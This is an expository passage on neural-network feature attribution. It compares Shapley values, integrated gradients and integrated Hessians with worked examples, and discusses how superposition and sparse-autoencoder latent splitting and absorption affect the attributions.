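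Belahcen and Mussard (2026) build a method from these pieces in *Aumann-SHAP* and test it on a function whose only interaction is x₁x₂², with a baseline of 0 and both inputs at 1. Each feature gets half of the interaction when there is one piece per feature, but the shares approach 1/3 for feature 1 and 2/3 for feature 2 as the number of pieces grows.

Counting pieces explains the thirds. If p₁ pieces of feature 1 and p₂ pieces of feature 2 are present, the interaction is worth p₁p₂²/k³, and

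p₁p₂² = p₁p₂ + p₁p₂(p₂ − 1).

The term p₁p₂ counts pairs with one piece from each feature, and p₁p₂(p₂ − 1) counts trios with one piece from feature 1 and two different pieces from feature 2, counting each trio twice because those two pieces can appear in either order. Splitting each group's contribution equally among its pieces gives feature 1 half of the contribution from pairs and a third of the contribution from trios. Pairs account for a fraction 1/k of the total, so feature 1 gets 1/3 + 1/(6k), which is 0.5 for one piece, about 0.42 for two and 0.35 for ten.

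Belahcen and Mussard treat the limit as the correct answer and the equal split as biased. This assumes that the straight path is the right one and that x₂ is the right scale for the second feature. If someone recorded u = x₂² instead, the function would be x₁u and integrated gradients would give each feature half. The Shapley value gives each feature half on either scale because it uses only the endpoints. This objection is weaker for features inside a network, where the coefficient multiplies a fixed direction in the activation vector. That fixes the coefficient's scale up to a constant, and rescaling by a constant doesn't affect integrated gradients.

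The choice of how to split interactions matters more often for some models than for others. On a credit-scoring dataset, Belahcen and Mussard compared the two ways of splitting them for 138 changes that would each get a rejected applicant accepted. The features' order of importance differed in 17 of the 138.

### Moving several features at a time

Another way to interpolate between the two methods is to group features rather than split them. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) puts the n features in a random order and moves them from the baseline to their actual values m at a time. It applies integrated gradients within each group and averages the results over all orders. This gives the Shapley value when m = 1, because each feature moves alone and receives its marginal contribution, and integrated gradients when m = n, because all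 the features move at once.

The intermediate cases blend the two. We can see this in the x₁x₂² example by keeping every input at 1 and adding a third feature that has no effect. With m = 2, features 1 and 2 fall in the same group in a third of the orders, where feature 1 gets 1/3 of the output and feature 2 gets 2/3. In another third of the orders, feature 2 moves last and gets all the credit. In the rest, feature 1 moves last and gets all the credit.

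| Step size m | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 |
| 3 (integrated gradients) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Schut and colleagues prove that every member of the family satisfies the same eight axioms, including completeness, linearity and equal treatment of interchangeable inputs, so we cannot use these axioms to choose between the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Other axioms do distinguish them. One is demand monotonicity, from work on cost sharing, which the discrete method satisfies and integrated gradients violated in the example with min(x₁, x₂).

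Integrated gradients can differ greatly from Shapley values on real networks. For a small classifier of clothing images, Schut and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 10,000 random orders and measured each method's squared error relative to them. Integrated gradients, estimated by random sampling, stayed above 1.1, while attributing zero to every pixel would score 1. Moving the pixels in eight or more groups brought the error close to zero.

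They also deleted pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and averaged the classifier's score over the deletions. A low average means the important pixels ranked near the top. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the average was 0.014 with eight groups and 0.060 with integrated gradients. The test favors methods close to the Shapley value, though, because it uses images with some pixels intact and the rest at baseline. Shapley values are computed from these coalitions, which integrated gradients never uses.

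### Applying integrated gradients to its own output

The integrated gradient of feature i is itself a function of the input. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) apply integrated gradients to that function, a method they call integrated Hessians. The result, Γᵢⱼ, is the part of feature i's attribution that comes from feature j.

With a baseline of zero, the derivation takes two steps. The attribution of feature i is

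φᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αx) dα.

For another feature j, differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ brings out a factor of α and a second derivative:

∂ⱼφᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ α ∂ᵢⱼF(αx) dα.

Integrated gradients then averages this slope over the points βx, with β running from 0 to 1, and multiplies by xⱼ. At βx the factor xᵢ becomes βxᵢ, so

Γᵢⱼ(x) = xᵢxⱼ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂ᵢⱼF(αβx) dα dβ.

The numbers ∂ᵢⱼF form the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the method its name. If j is i itself, xᵢ appears both in front of the integral and inside it. The product rule then produces an additional term with a first derivative:

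Γᵢᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αβx) dα dβ + xᵢ² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂ᵢᵢF(αβx) dα dβ.

For a baseline other than zero, xᵢ becomes xᵢ − bᵢ and the derivatives apply at b + αβ(x − b).

The double integral is simpler than it looks, because α and β enter only through their product s = αβ. The off-diagonal formula reduces to

Γᵢⱼ(x) = xᵢxⱼ ∫₀¹ s(−ln s) ∂ᵢⱼF(sx) ds.

The weight s(−ln s) is zero at both ends of the path from the baseline to the input and largest about 37% of the way along it. Its integral is 1/4, so when the second derivative is constant, the cell is a quarter of the product of that derivative and the two inputs.

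In the two-feature example, ∂₁₂F is 1.2, so each off-diagonal cell is 1.2/4 = 0.3. In each diagonal cell, the first-derivative term is the average of 3.2αβ, which is 0.8. The second derivative is 2, so its term adds 2/4 = 0.5, for a total of 1.3.

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of feature 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Attribution of feature 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

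Each row adds up to the feature's integrated gradient, and the whole table adds up to 3.2. Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness, and it follows from applying the completeness of integrated gradients twice. A related property, self-completeness, requires a feature's diagonal cell to equal its whole attribution if all its off-diagonal cells are zero. The table is also symmetric (Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ) if the second derivatives are continuous. Some papers report the two cells of a pair as one number, here 0.6.

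Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, express the method more compactly by writing Aᵢ for the operation that turns a function into feature i's integrated gradient, so that Γᵢⱼ is AᵢAⱼF. If F is a sum of functions of one feature each, AᵢAⱼF is zero whenever i and j differ. Applying a third operation gives attributions for triples of features. They fitted a statistical model to 500 noisy samples from a function with known products of two and three inputs, and the second- and third-order attributions recovered the pattern of interactions.

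### The XOR case

Janizek and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR (exclusive or), a function of two inputs that is high when exactly one of them is on. When both inputs are on, the output equals its baseline value, and integrated gradients gives each input 0. It also gives each input 0 when both are off, so the attributions are the same whether nothing happened or two effects cancelled.

Integrated Hessians distinguishes the case where both inputs are off from the case where both are on. With both off, all four cells are 0. With both on, the diagonal cells are 5.48 and the off-diagonal cells are −5.48, because each input raises the output on its own but the two cancel when combined. Integrating along the path is necessary here because the network's output is flat at all four corners. The Hessian at the input itself is therefore zero, and an interaction measure based on it alone is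 also zero.

The figure of 5.48 is not necessarily the output with one input on. A formula that computes XOR at the four corners, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, shows why. Each input alone produces 1, and the interaction is −2. With both on, the second derivative of −2 makes each off-diagonal cell −0.5. Every row must sum to 0, so each diagonal cell is 0.5, half of what the input produces alone.

The sign of an interaction can also be informative in language. Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives interacted positively with one another, even though each made the predicted sentiment more negative. Once a review contains one such word, another makes less difference, and the positive interaction corrects for counting each word's full effect.

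### Networks with ReLU

The derivation assumes that second derivatives exist and are informative, which isn't true for a ReLU network. The network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are all zero within each linear piece and undefined at the kinks where pieces meet.

When all three features of the earlier neuron, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ − 2), have coefficient 1, its output is 1 and integrated gradients gives each feature 1/3. The integrated Hessian treats every second derivative as zero, so its six off-diagonal cells are 0, even though the neuron needs all three features to produce any output. Each diagonal cell keeps only its first-derivative term, about 0.063. The nine cells add up to 0.19 instead of 1, so completeness fails too. The missing 0.81 comes from the kink, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1.

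Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

(Their paper has −βx in the exponent, a slip that would flip the curve left to right.) The constant β, unrelated to the variable of integration above, controls how sharp the bend is. The slope now rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of roughly 1/β, and the second derivative peaks there. As β grows, the neuron's off-diagonal cells approach 0.090 and its diagonal cells approach 0.153. Each row then adds up to 1/3 and the whole table to 1.

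This repair means explaining a slightly different network. With β = 10, the neuron still outputs 1.00 for all three features, but it outputs 0.07 for two of them instead of 0. A larger β makes this difference smaller but also narrows the peak, so a program needs more points along the path to sample it. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed has an upper bound, which grows with β². In their experiments, fewer than 300 points, and often about 50, were enough for the cells to add up approximately.

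### Leakage onto the diagonal

The two-feature example has separate effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of 1.2, but integrated Hessians gives 1.3, 1.3 and 0.6. It puts half of the interaction on the diagonal, where a reader would expect each feature's separate effect. Janizek and colleagues describe the diagonal cell as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but the subtraction removes only the part assigned to the off-diagonal cells. Self-completeness doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to features with no interactions.

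This happens because integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. The first application assigns half of the term 1.2f₁f₂, or 0.6f₁f₂, to feature 1. That half is still a product of both coefficients, so the second application splits it again: 0.3f₁f₂ goes to feature 2 and 0.3f₁f₂ returns to feature 1.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, make the complaint precise by defining a function's pure interactions with a version of the Möbius transform for continuous inputs. The function x₁x₂ is a pure interaction of its two inputs, so a method that reports pairs should credit all of it to the pair. They also prove that, under a continuity condition, how a gradient-based method treats products of powers determines its results on every function with a convergent power series, so we only need to know how integrated Hessians splits such products.

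For x₁ᵖx₂^q with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of p/(p + q). Applying it twice multiplies the shares:

- feature 1's diagonal cell gets p²/(p + q)²
- feature 2's diagonal cell gets q²/(p + q)²
- the pair gets 2pq/(p + q)².

The pair's share is at most 1/2, which it reaches when p = q. For x₁x₂⁹ it is 18%. In the higher-order version, the share that goes to the full interaction falls as equally weighted features are added. Applying integrated gradients three times to x₁x₂x₃ spreads the product over 27 cells, and the six that involve all three features receive 22% of it.

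Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the leak with x₁ + x₁x₂², where the interaction x₁x₂² has p = 1 and q = 2. Integrated Hessians assigns 1/9 of the interaction to feature 1's diagonal cell and 4/9 to feature 2's, so it counts 5/9 of the interaction as separate effects. At the same input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the interaction contributes 4 of the output's 5.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair |
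|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.44 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of Powers | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Integrated Hessians reverses the order of the separate effects by giving feature 2, which does nothing alone, a larger diagonal cell than feature 1. The Shapley value also leaks when applied twice, so gradients are not the cause. Baniecki and colleagues found the same fault when they applied integrated Hessians to a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that adds whole numbers. The method assigned a separate effect to a minus sign, which should have no effect without a number after it.

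### Two remedies and a reply

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose Sum of Powers as a remedy. It credits each feature with what it produces alone and each pair with its whole pure interaction. It divides each interaction among three or more features between the pairs of those features, according to the features' powers. For x₁x₂²x₃, the two pairs that contain feature 2 get 3/8 each and the remaining pair gets 1/4, while the Shapley-Taylor index would give each pair 1/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also propose an augmented version of integrated Hessians.

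Sum of Powers can be defined equivalently by comparing each feature's ordinary integrated gradient with the other feature absent and present. In the two-feature example, feature 1's integrated gradient is 1 without feature 2 and 1.6 with it, so feature 2 adds 0.6 to feature 1's attribution. Feature 1 also adds 0.6 to feature 2's, so the pair receives the full 1.2. When there are other features, the method averages the increase over the random orders in which they could be added.

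Baniecki and colleagues generalise this construction to any attribution method and call the results meta-attributions. They keep feature i present, treat its attribution as the value of a game among the other features, and compute each other feature's Shapley value in that game. Keeping feature i present prevents the leak because none of the increase can return to it. The two meta-attributions of a pair add up to its Sum of Powers value when the original method is integrated gradients, and to its Shapley-Taylor index when the original method is the Shapley value.

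Two features can affect each other's attributions by different amounts. For x₁ + x₁x₂² at the same input, feature 2 adds 4/3 to feature 1's integrated gradient, while feature 1 adds 8/3 to feature 2's. Meta-attributions need no second derivatives, so they work on ReLU networks without softplus. For the three-feature neuron, the version based on integrated gradients assigns 0 to each feature alone and 1/3 to each pair. Meta-attributions inherit the faults of the attribution method they are built on. With gradient times input, the values for x₁ + x₁x₂² add up to 13, but the output is 5.

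One defence of integrated Hessians is that the leak doesn't change any feature's total credit. It moves interaction credit from an off-diagonal cell to the diagonal cell in the same row, and Baniecki and colleagues themselves prove that each row still adds up to the feature's integrated gradient.

The leak may also leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. Janizek and colleagues trained networks on sums of 20 pairwise interactions among 10 features, then removed the interactions in order of estimated size. Integrated Hessians matched the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index at identifying the important interactions. One of their five tests used plain products of two features, where the leak halves every pair's value and so cannot change the order. Interactions that involve different powers of the features shrink by different factors, so in general the ranking can change.

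Whether the leak matters therefore depends on which cells someone uses. Rows are safe and off-diagonal cells are reasonable for finding candidate pairs, but a diagonal cell is a poor estimate of what a feature does alone. Measuring that directly takes only one run of the network per feature, with every other feature at its baseline. Subtracting the result from the feature's integrated gradient leaves its share of all interactions, which is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 in the two-feature example. Dividing that share correctly among particular partners is harder. Both Sum of Powers and meta-attributions do it by averaging over coalitions of the other features, which requires evaluating the combinations that integrated gradients avoid.

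## Do these methods take the overlap between feature directions into account?

The Shapley value and integrated Hessians take overlap into account only indirectly. Both start from the output as a function of the feature coefficients, so the angle between two feature directions affects an attribution only if it changes that function. Two features with perpendicular directions may therefore have a large interaction even when two with overlapping directions have none. In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so many sets of coefficients produce the same activation vector, and the attributions depend on which set one uses.

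### How an angle becomes an interaction

Write G(h) for the output as a function of the activation vector, and F for the same output as a function of the coefficients:

F(f₁, …, fₙ) = G(f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ)

Raising fᵢ slightly moves h along wᵢ, so the chain rule gives ∂F/∂fᵢ = wᵢ · ∇G(h). Differentiating again, this time with respect to fⱼ, gives

∂²F/∂fᵢ∂fⱼ = wᵢᵀ H wⱼ,

where H is the Hessian of G with respect to the activations. To evaluate the right-hand side, multiply H by wⱼ and take the dot product of the result with wᵢ.

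If H were the identity matrix, the interaction would equal the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ. For squared length, H is twice the identity, so the interaction is twice the overlap. In the two-feature example, this gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the same as before. Most other outputs depend more on some directions in h than on others, so the overlap alone doesn't determine the interaction.

In the extreme case, the output is linear, such as the readout along w₁, G(h) = w₁ · h. H is then zero, and no two features interact, whatever the angle between their directions. The overlap still affects the attributions. For h = (1.6, 0.8), the readout is 1.6, and both the Shapley value and integrated gradients attribute 1 to feature 1 and the remaining 0.6, which is interference from feature 2, to feature 2.

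Later layers can also cancel the overlap. In the two-feature example, the dot products of h with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) are f₁ and f₂. If the output is the sum of the squares of these dot products, it equals f₁² + f₂² and has no interaction, although the directions still overlap by 0.6. More generally, if we multiply every feature direction by an invertible matrix and the next layer undoes the multiplication, the angles between the directions can change, but F and all the attributions stay the same.

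Features with perpendicular directions can interact if they share neurons. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a dot product of zero, but both have a component on the first neuron. If the output is the square of that neuron's activation, it equals (0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂)², where f₁ and f₂ are the feature values, and expanding it gives the interaction term 0.96f₁f₂. If the output is instead the squared length of the whole activation vector, the second neuron contributes −0.96f₁f₂, and the two terms cancel.

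Shi and colleagues describe a construction that uses neurons shared between features to detect when two features are on together. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and has its own input dimension, so the feature directions are perpendicular. Each ReLU neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1. A neuron that receives only features 1 and 2 outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so its whole output is an interaction between them. The average output of the neurons connected to both features in a pair estimates whether both are on, provided that few features are on at once.

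### Three features in two dimensions

For a case of true superposition, take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. Let the output be a single neuron that reads along w₁ and adds a bias b:

ReLU(w₁ · h + b) = ReLU(f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2 + b)

Features 1 and 2 have a coefficient of 1 and feature 3 has a coefficient of 0, so neither method assigns it any credit.

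With b = 0, feature 1 alone produces 1. Feature 2 alone produces 0, because the ReLU clips its readout of −0.5. Together they produce 0.5. Averaging each feature's marginal contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives Shapley values of 0.75 for feature 1 and −0.25 for feature 2. The pair's interaction is 0.5 − 1 − 0 = −0.5.

Integrated gradients raises both coefficients together. At a fraction s of the way along the path, the readout is s − s/2 = s/2, which is positive for all s > 0. The neuron is therefore linear along the whole path, and its slopes of 1 and −0.5 are the attributions for features 1 and 2. Feature 1's attribution is larger than its Shapley value and feature 2's is more negative, because the path never includes a point where the ReLU removes feature 2's effect.

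Integrated Hessians needs the softplus approximation to ReLU here. As softplus approaches ReLU, the interaction value for features 1 and 2 shrinks towards zero, from about −0.13 when the sharpness constant β is 10 to −0.045 at 100 and −0.008 at 1,000. The two methods therefore give different results on whether these features interact.

Changing the bias shows where the disagreement comes from.

| Bias b | Shapley values of 1 and 2 | Pair interaction | Integrated gradients of 1 and 2 | Integrated Hessians, each ordered pair |
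|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75, −0.25 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.55, −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.6, −0.3 | −0.37 |
| −0.45 | 0.30, −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1, −0.05 | −0.09 |

The pair interaction in the third column stays at −0.5, while the integrated-Hessians value grows and then shrinks. Both are integrals of the second derivative ∂²F/∂f₁∂f₂, but over different sets of points. The pair interaction integrates it over all combinations of coefficients between the baseline and the input, here a square with sides of length 1. Integrated Hessians integrates it only along the diagonal of that square, with the weight s(−ln s).

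For a ReLU, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, which lies on the line f₁ = f₂/2 − b. For every bias between −0.5 and 0, this line crosses the square from the side f₂ = 0 to the side f₂ = 1, so the integral stays the same. The diagonal meets the line at s = −2b. With b = 0, they meet at the start of the path, where the weight is zero. With b = −0.2, they meet 40% of the way along, close to where the weight is largest, and the cell is 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.37. With b = −0.45, they meet near the end, where the weight is small again.

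At b = −0.2, the pair's two cells add up to −0.73, which is larger in magnitude than the whole interaction of −0.5. The diagonal cells offset the excess. They are about 0.97 for feature 1 and 0.07 for feature 2, although the features produce 0.8 and 0 alone. For products of powers, integrated Hessians assigned at most half of an interaction to the pair. That limit does not hold when the function has a kink, so the size of a cell in a ReLU network depends heavily on where the path crosses the kinks.

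How a method treats the bias can also remove the interaction. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) fold biases into the activations, so that a layer returns zero when its input is zero. In the example, the bias of −0.2 then grows along the path with the features, and the readout at s is 0.3s, which never crosses the kink. Integrated gradients gives 1, −0.5 and −0.2 for the two features and the bias, and the integrated-Hessians entry for the pair of features returns to zero. Because the readout never crosses the kink, Bushnaq and colleagues can save computation by replacing the integral with a single gradient at the input. Apollo Research lists the baseline for a folded-in bias among the choices for which it has no principled rule.

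The example also shows why an interaction is weak evidence that a network combines two features for a purpose. In the construction that Shi and colleagues describe, the network is meant to compute the interaction. Here the neuron reads feature 1, and feature 2 affects it only because the two feature directions overlap. If the directions were perpendicular, feature 2 would have no effect and the interaction would disappear. Shapley values and integrated Hessians don't distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart requires examining the directions and the weights that read them.

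### The argument from changing coordinates

Apollo Research argues for the straight path by adding a fifth requirement to the four in Friedman's theorem. Only path methods and their weighted averages satisfy those four, using paths along which each coordinate moves from its baseline to its final value without reversing direction.

The fifth is that if rotated axes make the activation vector point along the first one, that coordinate receives the full credit. The proof sketch shows that only the straight path achieves this for every function. Let L be the length of the activation vector, measured from the baseline, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the rotated coordinates. Up to a constant, the test function is

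F = y₁ exp(−c (y₂² + y₃² + …)).

The function rises along the first axis from 0 at the baseline to L at the input, and falls off to either side of the axis. The credit to the first coordinate is the integral of the exponential factor as y₁ goes from 0 to L. That factor is 1 on the axis and less than 1 elsewhere, so any path that leaves the axis while y₁ is rising gives the first coordinate less than L. By completeness, the remainder goes to coordinates that are zero at the input. The remainder is never negative on the permitted paths, so averaging several of them can't cancel it, and only the straight path gives the first coordinate all the credit.

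For example, let the activation vector be (1, 1), the baseline zero and c = 1, and take the path that raises the first original coordinate to 1 and then the second. L is 1.41, of which the direction along the vector gets 1.21. The perpendicular direction gets the other 0.20, although the vector has no component along it. Reversing the order gives the same amounts, so averaging the two orders does too.

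The first step of the argument needs repair. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out, Friedman proved his theorem for cost sharing, where a cost never falls when someone's demand rises and nobody's share is negative. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Attribution along a path that overshoots and turns back also meets the first four requirements, but it can give negative credit for a function that never decreases, which no average of steady paths can do. The paper restores the theorem for smooth functions by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baselines to their actual values. It extends the result to ReLU networks, provided that almost none of the paths run along a kink. The proof sketch needs this missing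 axiom to rule out cancellation, because the remainder can be negative on a path that turns back.

The fifth requirement also needs a more careful statement. If we rotate the axes so that the first one runs from the baseline to the input, and then compute Shapley values with the new coordinates as players, the first coordinate gets all the credit. The others are zero at both the baseline and the input, so they are null players. The Shapley value fails the requirement only if we must keep using the paths from the old axes, which change one old coordinate at a time and so leave the straight line from baseline to input. The requirement that singles out integrated gradients is therefore that the same path in activation space be used for every choice of axes. This is reasonable if the axes are arbitrary, but less compelling if one believes that the network has a preferred list of features and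 wants to credit those in particular.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients is also the only steady path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally and ignores changes of units. The condition on units suits features, because doubling a coefficient and halving its direction leaves the activation vector unchanged. It also fills a gap in Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that equal treatment alone singles out the straight path. Lundstrom and colleagues cite work by Lerma and Lucas that found other single paths with the same properties. The Shapley value, an average of several paths, also ignores units, so the uniqueness result does not count against it.

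A rotation produces perpendicular axes, and there are never more of them than dimensions. Features in superposition break both rules, but the useful part of the argument still applies to them. When all the coefficients grow from zero in proportion, h moves along the straight line from zero to its actual value, however many features there are. Let ḡ be the average gradient of G along that line. Then

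IGᵢ = (fᵢwᵢ) · ḡ.

A feature's credit depends on what it adds to the activation vector, fᵢwᵢ, and on ḡ. The way someone divides the rest of the vector among other features makes no difference. With b = 0 in the three-feature example, ḡ is w₁, and the formula gives w₁ · w₁ = 1 and w₂ · w₁ = −0.5. The off-diagonal cells of integrated Hessians have a similar form:

Γᵢⱼ = (fᵢwᵢ)ᵀ H̄ (fⱼwⱼ), where H̄ = ∫₀¹ s(−ln s) H(sh) ds.

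The Shapley value has no such formula. It uses the output at activation vectors made from subsets of the features, and a different list of features produces different subsets.

Without relying on the list, the natural answer to "which direction produced the output?" on a single input is the direction of the activation vector itself. In the discussion under Apollo Research's post, a member of the team notes that this would make every activation vector its own feature. A method therefore needs another way to find a small set of directions that the network reuses across inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to find them by taking the directions in which activations vary, rescaling them to equal variance, and rotating them to match the gradients of the next layer. This yields at most as many directions as the activation space has dimensions, so it assumes that there is no superposition. It worked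 on two small networks but gave no substantial improvement on two language models.

### When the coefficients are not unique

The example gave the coefficients as (1, 1, 0). In a trained network, researchers have to infer them from the activation vector h, which alone does not determine them. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves h unchanged. The following three sets of coefficients all give h = (0.5, 0.87), for which the neuron with b = 0 outputs 0.5.

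| Coefficients | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.75, −0.25, 0 | 1, −0.5, 0 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1.25, −0.5, −0.25 | 2, −1, −0.5 |

Every row adds up to 0.5, so completeness doesn't help choose between them. Neither do the later layers, which receive the same vector in each case. Integrated gradients has the same problem as the Shapley value. Its formula determines the credit for a given contribution fᵢwᵢ, but here the contributions differ from row to row. With n features and d dimensions, there are always at least n − d independent ways to change the coefficients without changing h. Shi and colleagues use the same three directions to make the stronger point that, if all three features can be active together, no decoder can tell (1, 1, 1) from (0, 0, 0), because both produce the zero vector.

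Two assumptions together select (1, 1, 0). The first is that coefficients are never negative, which rules out (0, 0, −1) but leaves every solution of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0, including (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). The second is sparsity, meaning a preference for a small sum of absolute values. The sums are 2 for (1, 1, 0), 1 for (0, 0, −1) and 5 for (2, 2, 1), so sparsity alone would give (0, 0, −1). The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and every vector is a non-negative combination of the two directions that border its sector.

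The sparse autoencoder builds in both assumptions, since its activation function returns no negative values and it has a penalty or limit on active latents. Both are reasonable for features such as "this text is in French". But if the network represented some property by a single direction with positive and negative coefficients, (0, 0, −1) would be the true description, and the attributions computed from (1, 1, 0) would go to two features that are absent.

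Even when the assumptions hold, the encoder only approximates the right coefficients. Suppose that at most two of the three features are ever active, each with a coefficient of 1, and that a latent ReLU(u · h + c) must equal f₁ on every input. It has to output 1 for w₁, w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃, so u must be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃. In a plane, this is possible only if u is zero, but then the latent outputs 1 on every input, including those without feature 1. One linear map followed by a ReLU can't recover the coefficients exactly, although the sector rule can.

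Recovering the coefficients is more likely to work in wide layers. Shi and colleagues report that if at most k of n features are active and the directions satisfy suitable conditions, minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values recovers them exactly with on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. The example above shows that wide angles alone do not guarantee this, since its three directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The result also assumes that the directions are known, but an autoencoder can only estimate them.

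### Splitting a latent

An autoencoder may also use two latents for one of the network's features. Suppose it represents feature 1 by two latents that both point along w₁, each with a coefficient of 0.5. The activation vector, the output and feature 2 are the same as before, with b = 0. Integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each of the two latents and still attributes −0.5 to feature 2, because w₂ · ḡ has not changed.

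The Shapley value of feature 2 does change, from −0.25 with a single latent for feature 1 to −1/3 with two. If feature 2 joins before both halves, the output stays the same, because the ReLU clips feature 2's readout. If it joins after one half, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, and if it joins after both, from 1 to 0.5. It therefore lowers the output by 0.5 whenever at least one half comes first, which happens in two thirds of the orders. With a single latent, feature 1 came first in only half of the orders. The two halves get 5/12 each, so feature 1's total rises from 0.75 to 0.83, the same amount by which feature 2's value falls.

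The interactions also change. The single pair interaction of −0.5 becomes two interactions of −0.5, one between feature 2 and each half, plus a three-way interaction of +0.5 that corrects for the double count. Someone who looked only at pairs would conclude that feature 2 takes part in twice as much interaction as before. Integrated Hessians instead divides its cells, so with b = −0.2, the cell of −0.37 becomes two cells of −0.18.

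Splitting feature 1 into more pieces moves feature 2's Shapley value further, to −0.35 with four pieces and towards −0.375 in the limit. Feature 2's value reaches its integrated gradient of −0.5 only if feature 2 is also split into ever smaller pieces. Splitting both features this way is the Aumann-Shapley construction, from which integrated gradients is derived.

Splitting is well documented in real autoencoders, but the clearest cases are milder than this one. Shi and colleagues describe a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that mention two names. A yes-or-no property concerning the order of the names was spread over at least ten latents, which were active on mostly separate sets of prompts. If only one of the ten is active on a given prompt, the number of active players stays the same, so the split doesn't change the Shapley values. The effect in the example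 requires several parts of a feature to be active at once.

That situation seems to occur. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. When an original latent is active on an input, all of its parts are present together, so replacing it with its parts would add players to the game. The Shapley values of the other latents could then change even though the network stayed the same. It is unknown whether the parts or the original latents are closer to the network's own features. Latents can also split when there are no finer features to find. In a test with data from two clusters, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity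 combined than the best dictionary of two latents.

Integrated gradients is reliable when a feature splits into parts, but it can give wrong attributions when an autoencoder moves part of one feature into another's latent, which is usually called absorption. Suppose feature 1 is "begins with S" and feature 2 is the word "short", so feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, and suppose their directions are perpendicular. On an input with both, h = w₁ + w₂. Two latents with directions w₁ and w₂ reconstruct h with a sparsity penalty of 2. The autoencoder can instead leave the first latent inactive and give the second the direction w₁ + w₂. If directions can have any length, as in the derivation that Shi and colleagues present, this still reconstructs h perfectly and lowers the penalty to 1. Now let the output be w₁ · h, which depends only on feature 1. Both methods give all the credit to the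 first latent before absorption and to the second after it.

Shi and colleagues report an example in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. A latent that responded to words beginning with S was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. An attribution on that word would correctly show that the "short" latent mattered, but a reader who relied on the latent's label would miss that it carried the information about the first letter.

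### Autoencoders that disagree about the players

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's latents depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They matched latents between autoencoders that differed only in the seed, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 30% of latents were shared for a 131,000-latent autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a 32,000-latent autoencoder on the smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

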